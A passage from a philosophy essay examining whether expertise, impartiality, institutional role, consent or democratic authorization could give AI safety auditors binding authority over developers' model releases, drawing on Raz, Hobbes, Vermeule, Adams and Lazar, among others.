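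Raz agreed that the adviser has no authority but denied that his test gave her any. In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (Raz, 2010), he pointed out that once she has told her client which fund to buy and the client believes her, the client knows what to buy as well as she does and no longer needs to obey her to act well. McBride draws the general principle that an adviser fails Raz's test on any question where her instruction has left them both knowing the same thing. According to Peter's *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019), Raz added that expertise does matter to practical authority, "but only when it is mixed with other considerations", such as the need to coordinate or to have someone fix a boundary that the reasons leave vague.

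Raz's reply fits audit findings fairly well. Once the auditor has shared the wording that gets past the safeguard and the developer has reproduced the result, both know that the safeguard fails one time in five. The reply doesn't depend on whose money or safety is at stake, so the auditor's advice doesn't become an order just because the danger falls on strangers instead of the client.

Grounding an auditor's authority in expertise affects whom the developer wrongs by ignoring the auditor's advice. Viehoff gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger has a duty to try to save the patient, so he ought to do what the doctor says. If he goes back to his seat instead, he surely wrongs the patient, and it would be odd for the doctor to complain of disobedience.

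The doctor can still complain on the patient's behalf. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain that, for Darwall, if someone steps on your foot, you have a special standing to demand that they stop, and everyone else has some standing to demand it too, as members of the moral community. An auditor can likewise demand that a developer not endanger strangers, which is more than a financial adviser can demand of a client. But the hobbyist can demand it too, and either can demand only that the developer do its existing duty, whereas Raz was trying to explain the power to give people new duties.

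Raz's reply is incomplete because it assumes that the client believes the adviser. If he stubbornly refuses to, she still knows better than he does, and she seems to regain her authority. That would be absurd when the advice is about a retirement fund. It is less absurd for a developer that refuses to believe a sound finding, because its stubbornness will harm other people and somebody ought to be able to stop it. Still, this explains why advice isn't enough without establishing who may give the order.

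Star and Delmas think Darwall dismisses expertise too quickly. They say that if a stranger yells that the ice under your feet is giving way, the warning has authority even if you owe the stranger nothing. They also compare a stranger who has somehow gathered accurate information about you with a life coach you hired to do the same. Both might give you the same excellent instructions, but Raz can say that only the coach has authority, because you have good grounds for trusting only the coach.

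An established auditor's expertise could explain why a developer should trust it over a hobbyist on a long biology report that the developer can't easily check. It can't explain this when the hobbyist reports a simple way around a safeguard, because the developer can try the method in a few minutes and then has equally good grounds for believing either of them. If the auditor still has a power that the hobbyist lacks in such cases, greater trust in its expertise can't be the reason.

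### Giving advice great weight

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, argues that people can usually get the benefits of expert advice without obeying it, by giving it great weight while keeping the freedom to overrule it. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against the latest research. They have good reason to check because their main doctor is often a generalist who can't keep up with every field, even if they should usually take the advice in the end.

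Himma allows exceptions. Second-guessing an adviser might be too dangerous if the adviser were infallible and always sincere, or if you knew you were hopeless at judging the advice. Whether an exception applies depends on the gap in expertise between you and the adviser. A large AI developer seems able to judge an auditor's advice, because it employs researchers who can scrutinize the auditor's methods. A start-up with five engineers and no biologist is less able to do so. The argument from expertise is therefore strongest for binding small companies, although the most capable models tend to come from large ones. Commercial pressure might strengthen the argument for binding a large developer, if it leads the developer to overrule its auditor in just the cases where the auditor is right.

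Himma also makes a more radical argument, about an adviser who never makes a moral mistake and only tells you to do what morality already requires. You would always have to do what she said, but only because morality required it. If she told you not to steal and you stole, you would be guilty of theft, but no guiltier for having disobeyed her. If perfect knowledge doesn't create a duty to obey, it is hard to see how an auditor's merely better knowledge could.

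Himma's example is clever, but the adviser's infallibility makes it too easy. A perfect adviser's orders never differ from your other duties, so the example can't show whether they carry any weight of their own. Real auditors make mistakes, and we want to know whether a developer must comply when it thinks, perhaps correctly, that the auditor has made one. Raz would say that it must if it does better over many decisions by complying, and Himma's example doesn't refute that.

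His more persuasive objection to Raz compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia always make exactly the laws that reason supports, but they regard their citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them. In Consentia, the elected officials judge no better than anyone else, but they consult the citizens and can lose their jobs. Under Raz's test, Coercia seems to be legitimate, and the test gives no reason to think that Consentia is. Most people would say the opposite. Raz could answer that passing his test isn't always enough for legitimacy, but then expertise isn't always enough to give an auditor authority over a developer either. An auditor that was always right but never let a developer reply would be somewhat like Coercia's officials.

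### Who knows what about a model

The developer usually knows its own model best, although the discussion so far has assumed that the auditor is the better judge. The developer trained the model, has used it for months and knows what it plans to change after launch. The auditor may have had a week with the model, and much of what it knows came from the developer.

"Knowing best" can mean several things, however, and the biology case shows why it matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon from the model. The developer reasons that one in five will get an answer, that its account monitoring will catch 80% of those, and that one in a thousand of the rest could do anything with what they learned. That comes to one successful misuse every 500 years:

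50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year

The auditor objects that attackers don't give up after one refusal. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of working, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With the other numbers unchanged, misuse would succeed about once every 112 years:

50 × 0.89 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0089 a year

The auditor's correction relies on knowledge of evaluation methods: how attackers behave, how to get a model to show what it can do, and what conclusions a test supports. Specialists who have seen many developers' models are likely to have this knowledge. An evaluator staffed by biologists may also be better than an AI company at judging whether an answer would help an amateur. But large developers employ specialists too, and run most of the evaluations reported in their own system cards. Confidentiality agreements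 may also keep an evaluator from using at one company what it learned at another.

The developer could then reply that someone who tries ten times also gives the monitors ten chances to notice. The 80% might really be 95%. Finding out requires knowledge of this particular model and the systems around it, and only the developer has the necessary account data. If the developer is right about the 95%, misuse would succeed about once every 450 years, close to its first estimate. But a developer can know a great deal about its own system and still miss its faults, as the METR case suggests.

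Neither the auditor nor the developer could have reached the best estimate alone. The argument from expertise depends on one of them being the better judge, to whom the other should defer, but here they would judge best together. That is a good reason to make them share what they know before anyone decides, but a weaker reason to let either one's judgment replace the other's.

### How much risk is acceptable

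Even if an auditor and a developer share everything and agree on an estimate of once every 112 years, they may still weigh that danger differently against the benefits of release. The right decision may also depend on whether the people in danger are the ones who benefit, and whether anyone asked them. Being good at breaking safeguards or building models is not evidence of being good at weighing these things.

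Estlund and Viehoff both grant that moral questions have better and worse answers, and that some people are better at finding them. But Viehoff argues that the rest of us can't agree on who those people are. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell a good shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, and patients can compare how many people different doctors cure. But you can assess a person's record of moral decisions only by using your own moral judgment, so people with different moral views will pick different experts.

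People with different priorities would likewise trust different auditors. A developer that cares most about getting new tools to defenders would think an auditor wise if the auditor shared that priority. Someone who fears a pandemic above all else would choose a different auditor. Each might sincerely believe they had found the better judge, and no auditor would have authority over both. Peter similarly argues that expertise cannot settle complicated, contested questions. People then need a decision they can hold one another to without knowing who is right, such as that of an arbitrator they appointed together.

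Expertise can do more to ground authority once somebody has settled how much risk is acceptable. Peter, borrowing an idea from the philosopher David Enoch, thinks an expert's directive can bind people when it triggers a reason they already have. In Enoch's example, drivers have a reason to stop if anyone steps into the road, and a pedestrian who steps out triggers it.

An audit finding could trigger a duty, as the pedestrian's step does. If the developer already has a duty to meet a standard of at most one failure in fifty attempts, a finding of one failure in five triggers its duty to wait. The auditor's expertise explains why its figure should override the developer's more optimistic one, as long as the auditor is clearly better at this kind of measurement and the developer can find that out.

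Expertise could support many findings, such as that a monitor misses some of the traffic it should cover, that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, or that the developer's own test was too weak to support the developer's conclusion. But it could support a finding that the remaining risk is too high only if someone with the right to do so had already defined "too high." If the developer had set its own limit of one failure in fifty, it might change the limit to one in four the night before launch. The auditor's skill at measuring failure rates, however great, would give it no right to forbid the change.

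## Impartiality as the ground of authority

Many people would let an independent auditor decide whether a model is released, even if the developer's engineers know more, because the developer has a lot to gain from the release and the auditor should have nothing to gain. Orth (2023) notes that the great compilation of Roman law already contained this idea in the maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause, which lawyers still cite as *nemo iudex in causa sua*.

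In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke used the maxim against a college of physicians, which had legal power to fine and imprison people who practiced medicine without a license and apparently kept part of the fines. According to *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012), Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The physicians presumably knew more about medicine than he did, but he didn't think their knowledge justified the arrangement.

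### Hobbes and Locke on the interested judge

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that, since we presume people act for their own benefit, "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". John Locke made a similar argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Without a government, people have to judge for themselves whether others have wronged them. Locke thought self-love would make them favor themselves and their friends, and anger would make them punish others too harshly. His remedy was a common judge with no stake in the quarrel. He added that absolute monarchs are only men, so a king who judges his own case is prone to the same bias.

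One argument for impartiality is that it makes decisions more accurate. Judges with a stake in the outcome make more mistakes, mostly in their own favor, so someone without a stake decides better. If that is true of AI developers, it could help an auditor pass Raz's test. But the argument rests on a factual claim about bias, so a developer with no bias could ignore it.

Hobbes had a second argument for that case. Even if someone is fit to judge their own cause, fairness gives both parties the same advantages, so "if one be admitted to be judge, the other is to be admitted also". Both would then be judges and the dispute would continue. Even if the developer in the biology case is perfectly unbiased, the people whom a misused model might harm can still ask why the developer gets to decide how much danger they live with. Its fair-mindedness doesn't answer their question, because some of them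 are fair-minded too.

Fairness also involves trust. Hobbes said that an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory has taken "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe", and that nobody can have a duty to trust him. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, on the legal blog Take Care, applies a similar idea to a president who shuts down an investigation of himself because he knows he is innocent. People who doubted his innocence learn nothing from the shutdown, because a guilty president would have done the same. Likewise, a developer's announcement that its own model is safe enough gives outsiders little assurance even when it is correct, since a biased developer would have announced it too.

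These arguments from fairness hold even if the developer is unbiased. If everyone could also see this, the worry about trust would disappear, but people could still object that one party was deciding for the other.

Raz's test can give fairness some weight. If a developer owes the people it endangers a decision they have grounds to trust, that duty is one of the reasons that apply to the developer, and the developer can't fulfill it by deciding alone, however good its judgment. Deferring to an impartial auditor might then help the developer act on its reasons, even if the auditor is slightly less accurate. But impartiality can't make up for much inaccuracy, since a coin flip is perfectly impartial and would still be a bad way to decide whether to release a model.

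The argument from fairness is weaker when people impose similar risks on one another. A driver who overtakes a truck decides, without an arbitrator, how much danger the oncoming drivers face. But she is subject to speed limits she didn't set, and the oncoming drivers overtake trucks too, so everyone gets roughly the same freedom and bears roughly the same risk. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm impose no comparable risk on its developer. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model that might help someone make a weapon than for one that sometimes gives bad restaurant advice.

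### The same case file read from different sides

Researchers can test whether interest distorts judgment, and by how much. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the students guessed the award made by a Texas judge who had read the same pages, and earned a dollar if they came within $5,000. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both students lost money for every five minutes that passed without one.

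*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes an experiment in which some students learned which side they were on before reading a case file, while others read it and made their guesses about the case first. The two sides' guesses were further apart among students who knew their side from the start, and those pairs were less likely to settle. The smaller gap in the second group is unsurprising, since those students had no side to favor when they guessed. More interestingly, they then bargained with the same interests as the first group and still settled more often. Forming a neutral view first seems to have protected them from favoring their own side. An AI developer can't start from a neutral view, because it knows which side it is on before it runs the first test.

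*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later version of the experiment, with 49 pairs of business students who all knew their roles before reading the case. In the ordinary condition, the motorcyclists' guesses of the judge's award averaged $21,783 more than the drivers', though the actual award was only $30,560, and about 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other condition, students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, the same researchers had simply told people about the bias, which had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

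The effect on bargaining may be weaker than these numbers suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Their statistical analysis put most of the weight on there being no effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success.

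There is better evidence that taking a side biases people's predictions. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students took roles, assigned more or less at random, in a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading and then predicted who would win. About 50% of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who played judges and 20% of those who argued against it. Most students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students beforehand to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

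Spamann's students had no money at stake and had already finished arguing when they made their predictions, so people can be biased without a financial motive. A safety researcher who owns no shares in the company but has spent six months building a safeguard may overrate it for similar reasons. But as Spamann points out, his result is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. Nobody can infer from it that a particular developer is biased, and only developers' actual record can show how often they are.

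The experiments also concern questions on which reasonable people could disagree. A developer can more easily fool itself about whether the answers that got past a safeguard would help an amateur than about whether the safeguard failed one time in five. If bias matters in the biology case, it probably matters most in judging how serious the weakness is.

### When a less expert auditor judges better

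An auditor can know less than a developer and still make better decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's danger could be scored from 0 to 100, and that the launch of any model above 50 should be delayed. One model in ten has a true score of 60 and the others have 40. The developer knows its models well, so its errors have a standard deviation of only 10 points, but its estimates are too low on average because it wants to launch. The auditor's estimates are right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

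| Who judges | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 25% | 25% |
| Developer, 15 points too low | 69% | 1% |
| Developer, 5 points too low | 31% | 7% |
| Developer, unbiased | 16% | 16% |

The auditor prevents about 44 more unsafe releases per 1,000 models than the most biased developer does, but wrongly stops about 222 more safe ones. Deferring to the auditor is therefore better for that developer if an unsafe release is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If the developer's estimates are only 5 points too low, an unsafe release has to be about 30 times as bad for deferring to be better. An unbiased developer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the auditor, so it should never defer for the sake of accuracy. Whether this auditor passes Raz's test depends on how biased the developer is.

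An auditor's lack of knowledge can outweigh the benefit of its impartiality. Suppose a different auditor has so little access to the model that its estimates have a standard deviation of 40 points. It would release 40% of the unsafe models and stop 40% of the safe ones. The most biased developer could still have reason to defer to it if an unsafe release is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful stop. The developer whose estimates are 5 points too low would make fewer errors of both kinds than this auditor, so it should rely on its own judgment despite its bias.

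A biased developer could also correct itself. If it knew its estimates were 15 points too low, it could add 15 to each and do better than either auditor. This is close to Hurd's point that self-doubt should change what you believe rather than make you obey. But the developer would have to know the size of its bias, and when Babcock and colleagues warned people about their bias, those people didn't think they had any.

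An impartial auditor may be better placed to make the correction. Without knowing much biology, it could compare the developer's past estimates with later test results and notice that the estimates were nearly always too low. Correcting for this would still use the developer's knowledge but remove much of the bias. The auditor would need to see the raw results, however, because a developer that expected a correction might lower its estimates even further.

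Listing weaknesses is an easier remedy. It reduced the gap between the two sides by almost 80% in the 1997 experiment, and a developer could require its staff to do it before every release. If it worked as well for them as for business students, the argument from accuracy would be much weaker. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer that its staff had done it sincerely.

### What impartiality costs

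Vermeule calls the maxim a half-truth and points out that American law constantly breaks it. Members of Congress vote on their own pay, and judges rule on requests to remove them from a case for bias. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board both to investigate doctors and to decide their cases, an arrangement similar to the one Coke condemned. Vermeule thinks many such arrangements are sensible because impartiality can require giving up other benefits.

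Impartial judges often know less than people with a stake in the decision, who have the most reason to learn about it. Vermeule also worries that impartial judges will lack "energy", his term for the motivation to act at all. A developer's engineers will work all weekend to fix a flaw that is holding up a launch, while an auditor who gains nothing from the launch may not look at the fix until Monday. Neutral judges also cost money. In local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines until the last few rounds because a referee for every match would be too expensive. Developers could similarly judge routine updates themselves and bring in an outside judge only for models that might be very dangerous. Vermeule notes that players' calls become more self-serving as a match nears its end, which is a reason to have a referee there when the stakes are highest.

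Vermeule concludes that it is never enough to show that someone is judging their own cause, and that we also have to ask whether the alternatives would be better. This seems right, and it means that a developer's interest in a release can't by itself give an auditor authority. But it doesn't show that developers should decide, because many of Vermeule's examples include what he calls substitute protections. Members of Congress set their pay in public and then face the voters. At the convention that wrote the US Constitution, Roger Sherman even feared that they would pay themselves too little. People who live with the risk from an AI model can't vote its developer out. They may be able to sue, and the developer may fear bad publicity, but these protections would do little for them if the harm were a pandemic.

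Vermeule's argument suggests a compromise. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, a rule that James Madison proposed so that a bare majority couldn't abuse the power. A developer could likewise keep the right to overrule an auditor, but only if two-thirds of its board agreed and published their reasons. This would still make use of the developer's knowledge and would make self-serving decisions harder. It would do less for fairness, since one party would still decide for the other.

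Sometimes no impartial judge is available. Vermeule quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who observed that whoever has the last word is always, in a sense, ruling on the acceptability of their own view. An auditor with power over "safeguards" might have to decide whether that word covers the developer's monitoring of customer accounts, and would then be deciding the extent of its own power. Letting someone else settle that question would be better, though whoever had the final say would face the same problem.

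### Auditors who lose nothing from delay

An auditor with no stake in a release may still have a self-interested reason to block it. If it clears a model that later helps someone make a weapon, everyone will know who cleared it. But if it blocks a harmless model, probably nobody will ever find out that the model was harmless, and the developer and its users will bear the loss. Hobbes ruled out arbitrators who get "greater profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory, and auditors get much of their honor from finding flaws.

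Their role may also bias auditors, as it does law students. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. The researchers told them to be fair and objective, but the side they worked for still biased their judgments. An auditor who spends a week trying to break a safeguard may come to think it worse than it is.

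Suppose that the first auditor's estimates are 10 points too high. It would release only 9% of the unsafe models but stop half of the safe ones. The most biased developer would still do better by deferring if an unsafe release is more than about 7 times as bad as a wrongful stop, compared with 5 times for the neutral auditor. Excessive caution is therefore a weak objection when the danger is a pandemic, but a much stronger one when the worst likely result is some embarrassing output, because stopping half of all safe models would then do more harm than good.

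An audit firm could reduce the bias by separating the people who look for flaws from those who decide what to do about them. Vermeule notes that US law requires this separation within federal agencies, except at the top. The people deciding could also hear from users whom a delay would harm. If the public wants extra caution, writing it openly into the standard is better than relying on auditors to exaggerate.

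### Any stranger is impartial

Impartiality is also too common to explain why one auditor in particular should have authority. Billions of people gain nothing from the release of a given model, and a hobbyist who tests it at home may be as impartial as any professional. If impartiality were enough, all of these people could give the developer orders, and the developer couldn't obey them all.

Requiring expertise as well would exclude the window washer but not the hobbyist, and it would still leave several evaluators who might disagree. A more promising reply is that the arguments from Hobbes and Locke mainly show who should not judge. Hobbes first said that people in a dispute ought to submit it to an arbitrator, then explained who was unfit to be one. The developer may similarly have a duty to accept some impartial judge, even though this duty doesn't specify which one.

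Two neighbors who disagree about the boundary between their gardens owe it to each other to accept a neutral surveyor, but no surveyor may move the fence without being appointed. A neighbor who turns down every surveyor wrongs the other, and a developer that refused every outside judge would likewise wrong the people it puts at risk. But the developer couldn't fully meet its duty by choosing an auditor on its own, since it could choose a lenient one. For a particular auditor's decision to bind, someone besides the developer must have a say in appointing that auditor.

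## Institutional role as the ground of authority

Appointment can give a surveyor, judge or building inspector powers that equally skilled and neutral people lack. On this view, an AI auditor binds a developer because of the office it holds. This explains why an equally skilled hobbyist can't give orders, but people can also hold offices that should never have been created.

### How rules create legal powers

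The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that laws are commands a sovereign backs with threats. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that many laws don't fit this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* explains that one can read a tax law as a command to pay, but the rules for making wills and contracts don't command anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes such rules as giving people a power to create, change and end rights and obligations. A will made without the required witnesses is invalid, but the person who made it hasn't broken the law.

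A legislature could create binding auditors in the same way. Suppose it passed a rule that a developer may not release a model for 60 days after an accredited auditor signs a finding that a safeguard has failed. The auditor's signature would then give the developer a new legal duty. If the hobbyist signed the same finding, the developer would have no such duty, because no rule gives the hobbyist's signature that effect. The rule would also limit the auditor's power to the field of accreditation, so an auditor accredited for biology could not stop a model over its security.

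Hart's account explains how an auditor could have legal power but leaves open whether it should.

### Justifying the practice first

*The Role of Authority* (2011), by the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz, offers a way to fill this gap. Hershovitz denies that authority has one characteristic function, such as helping people act on their reasons. Even if it did, he argues, being able to perform that function wouldn't be enough to give anyone authority. He looks instead at roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and holds that to justify a role's authority, we have to justify the practice the role belongs to.

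In a restaurant kitchen, a junior cook may have a better palate than the head chef, but the other cooks can ignore her if she tells them to throw out a sauce. They can't ignore the same order from the head chef. Justifying his authority means justifying an arrangement in which one person decides what leaves the kitchen, which is easy when forty dinners have to go out by nine. His authority covers only the work of the kitchen and doesn't extend to the cooks' private lives.

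For AI, the question would then be whether a good system for deciding on releases would include auditors with binding power, not whether a particular auditor has better judgment than a particular developer. To answer it, we would have to know who appoints the auditors, what standard they apply, how a developer can appeal, and what happens to an auditor that makes serious mistakes. If the system is justified, an auditor can bind even a developer with better judgment, just as a referee can overrule a player who had a better view. This means nobody has to work out which developers deserve the pharmacologist's exemption.

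A role can also determine whom the developer has to answer to, which was Darwall's worry about the financial adviser. Hershovitz (2011), in *The Authority of Law*, suggests that the point of authority may be to create relationships of accountability, not to help people conform to reason.

Raz's defenders may suspect that this argument still relies on his test, since the obvious way to justify a system of audits is to show that it leads to better releases. The argument does rely on the test to some extent, because a system that made releases more dangerous would be indefensible whatever its other merits. But a practice can also be valuable because it ends disputes, lets rivals trust each other or gives the people at risk a say. A more serious difficulty is that teaching and parenting are old practices with well-known faults, while defenders of binding audits for the most capable AI models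 have to justify a practice that is still mostly a proposal.

### George and the weapons factory

Sometimes the best way to do what you ought to do is to obey someone who has no right to your obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that the philosopher Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George knows he would be worse at the job than any other candidate, so he accepts to slow production. As long as he follows his orders, he keeps a more capable person out of the post. He complies with his own reasons better by obeying than by acting on them directly, so Raz's test seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him.

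Hardly anyone would accept this. Raz might reply that the Nazis have only a power to give George duties, not a right to rule him, but even that seems far too generous. According to the encyclopedia, authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. On this view, Nazi Germany's traffic rules might have had some authority, but the orders to George were thuggery, even though he had good reason to comply.

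David Estlund makes the same point with the example of a dictator's child. The child gives an order, and his father's government will respond with violence if nobody carries it out. People have an excellent reason to obey, but the child has no authority. Suppose the hobbyist who found the flaw in the biology case threatens to publish it on launch day unless the developer waits a month to launch. The developer should probably wait. But even if the hobbyist is right about the flaw, his threat gives him no authority over the developer.

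### Trustworthiness and responsibility

Raz's test looks at authority from the side of the person who obeys. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, asks what also has to be true of the person giving the orders. When you obey someone, you make yourself vulnerable to their mistakes and bad faith, and they have demanded that you do so. Adams concludes that one person has authority over another only if four conditions hold:

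- The subject already has a duty, and it is important enough to override the right to decide for oneself.
- The subject is more likely to fulfill that duty by following the other person's commands, which is essentially Raz's test.
- The person in command understands and accepts the responsibility of commanding.
- The person in command is trustworthy enough, given how vulnerable obedience makes the subject.

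Adams holds that trustworthiness requires both competence and a commitment to the right reasons. In his main example, you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, when you find badly injured hikers. You must do what she says. But if she mainly wants to study hiking injuries, you should check her instructions against your own judgment, however good a doctor she is. The Nazis fail the conditions on responsibility and trustworthiness, so they have no authority over George. The financial adviser fails the condition on duty, because nobody has a duty to invest well.

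A developer's duty not to put strangers in serious danger satisfies that condition easily. The condition on responsibility is harder for auditors to meet. An auditor that orders a delay shares responsibility for the results, such as an attack on a hospital that the new model would have helped to prevent. If its contract disclaims all such responsibility, it is claiming the power to bind the developer while accepting only an adviser's liability. An auditor secretly working for a rival would fail on trustworthiness, like the doctor who is there for her research, though it might search hard for flaws and find real ones, and the developer might do better by obeying it.

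Adams applies the conditions to whole institutions rather than to the people in them. An institution's commitment to the right reasons can consist in its rules and its ways of holding officials to account, so a single official needn't be trustworthy if the system behind her is. An ambitious tester who enjoys embarrassing AI companies could therefore take part in a binding audit, as long as other people check the findings.

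Adams's conditions still don't pick out a single authority. Suppose two equally skilled and caring doctors on the hike disagree about whether to move an injured man. Each meets all four conditions, and you can't obey both. A developer with two good auditors could be in the same position. One of them might have authority because the developer agreed to obey it, because the public chose it, or because somebody had to do the job and this auditor was already doing it.

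### Consent by contract

The simplest of these is consent. Raz thought consent alone could do little to establish authority, because it counts only if the authority passes an independent test, usually Raz's own. Adams gives consent a bigger role. It can create a duty where none existed, which is how employers gain authority over their employees.

Suppose a developer signs a contract in January, promising to delay any model whose biology safeguard fails more than one time in fifty in its auditor's tests. In June the auditor reports one failure in five, and the developer wants to withdraw from the contract. It must still delay the model. An agreement that lapsed as soon as one side regretted it would be worthless, and the developer presumably signed to reassure people about this situation. It is bound even if it signed only because its largest customers insisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of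 Philosophy points out that people often make commitments to avoid something terrible, as when they pay for health insurance, and we don't think those commitments are void.

The contract may be weaker than the promise behind it, however. It might let the developer cancel on 30 days' notice. Courts usually award damages for a broken contract instead of ordering the party to keep it, so if the damages were $2 million and the delay would cost $50 million, the developer might choose to break its promise, launch and pay. The two parties can also release each other from the contract. An auditor that hopes to be hired again might agree that one in fifty was too strict. Requiring a third party, such as a public body, to consent to any change in the terms would help.

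The strangers whom the model might harm didn't sign the contract between the developer and the auditor. This hardly matters when the auditor stops a release, because a developer is generally free to hold back its own product and can let someone else decide when to do so. It matters much more when the auditor clears a release, because two companies can't accept a danger on behalf of everyone else. The developer's consent can therefore give the auditor the authority to block a release, but the auditor's approval doesn't change what the developer owes strangers. This is a good reason for a contract to give the auditor a veto and nothing more.

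Using AI products or not objecting to them doesn't show that the strangers tacitly consented. David Hume considered a similar argument about people who stay in the country where they were born. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying on board doesn't show that he agrees to anything. People who object to the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic have even less choice, because they have no way to escape it.

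Developers haven't tacitly agreed to obey auditors either. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that behavior counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way. When six companies pledged in September 2026 to work with outside auditors, they agreed to have their models examined, and people don't usually understand that as agreeing to obey the examiner.

Always requiring consent would also make the developers that most need an auditor the least likely to have one. A careful developer may well agree to be bound, but a reckless one can refuse.

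### Authorization by the public

A legislature could create the office of auditor whether or not developers agreed. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) argues that an authority's origin can matter more than the quality of its decisions. He doesn't care whether his guitar teacher learned to teach from books or from experience, as long as his own playing improves. But people object when a government makes important decisions behind closed doors, even if the decisions are good. Raz's test doesn't account for this objection because it applies only to the directives, not to how they were made.

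Like Viehoff, Hershovitz thinks that moral experts are hard to identify. If nobody has a special claim to know how much danger is acceptable, treating people as equals means letting them all take part in deciding. In his words, "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right." He accepts that a fair procedure would defeat its own purpose if it kept producing disasters. Even one disaster might be unacceptable with the most dangerous models.

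Defenders of Raz could try to include fair procedure in his test. If a developer owes the people it endangers a say in the decision, that duty is another reason that applies to the developer, and obeying a publicly authorized auditor would help it act on that reason. Hershovitz objects that this makes the test empty, because any true theory of legitimacy could be added in the same way. He also thinks the test concerns a directive's subject matter, so a directive about drugs should help people make better decisions about drugs, not help them decide in the right way. The first objection seems right about a defender who adds a new reason for every counterexample. The second is less convincing here, because when a company decides whether to endanger people, its duty to them seems to be part of the subject matter.

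Christiano explains why a vote can bind even those who lose it. When people have to live under common rules but disagree about what those should be, nobody can get their way without someone else losing. An equal vote at least treats everyone's judgment as equally important. If you act on your own view anyway, you claim a greater say than your fellow citizens, so you have a duty to comply even if the majority was wrong.

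Suppose a legislature votes that no developer may release a model whose biology safeguard fails more than one time in fifty, and names the bodies that may measure the failure rate. The head of an AI company might think, perhaps correctly, that one in ten would be a better limit. She can say so, vote for candidates who agree, and lobby for a change, probably much more effectively than most people can. But if she releases a model that fails one time in twenty, which meets her limit but not the legislature's, she puts her own judgment above everyone else's.

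The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theories of this kind give the elected assembly authority in its own right, while the executive and the courts have authority as means of carrying out and limiting its decisions. The auditor in this example, which isn't itself a democratic body, would get its authority in the second way if it measured failures against a limit set by the legislature. By setting that limit, the legislature would have decided how much risk is too much, a question that expertise couldn't settle. A statute that only authorized the auditor to measure would give it no authority to enforce a stricter limit of its own.

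In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) evaluates power by asking what it is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. He applies these questions to the Facebook Oversight Board. He thinks its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. An auditor chosen and empowered solely by a developer would have the same problem, however good its work was.

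Lazar's other example is closer to a decision about releasing a model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted to use smartphones to trace the contacts of infected people. A central database would have helped human contact tracers but threatened privacy. Apple and Google settled the matter by adopting a decentralized system that couldn't support the tracers' work. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) sets aside whether the companies weighed privacy and health correctly and argues that the decision belonged to democratic countries' public health authorities.

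A developer that decides a model's benefits outweigh its risks to the public makes much the same kind of choice. Lazar's argument therefore counts equally against letting the developer decide and letting a private auditor with no public mandate decide, so moving the choice from one to the other wouldn't help. However, Lazar allows that unaccountable power can be justified in a grave emergency. If an auditor discovered the night before a launch that a model would help almost anyone make a weapon, requiring the auditor to wait for a vote would be absurd.

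Democratic authorization also raises the question of which public should decide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a pandemic would spread to other countries. People in Brazil would have little reason to object to an American law that let auditors stop dangerous models, because it would protect them too. A law that declared a model safe enough would be harder to justify to them, because American voters can't accept a risk on their behalf any more than two companies can.

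### A common judge for rivals

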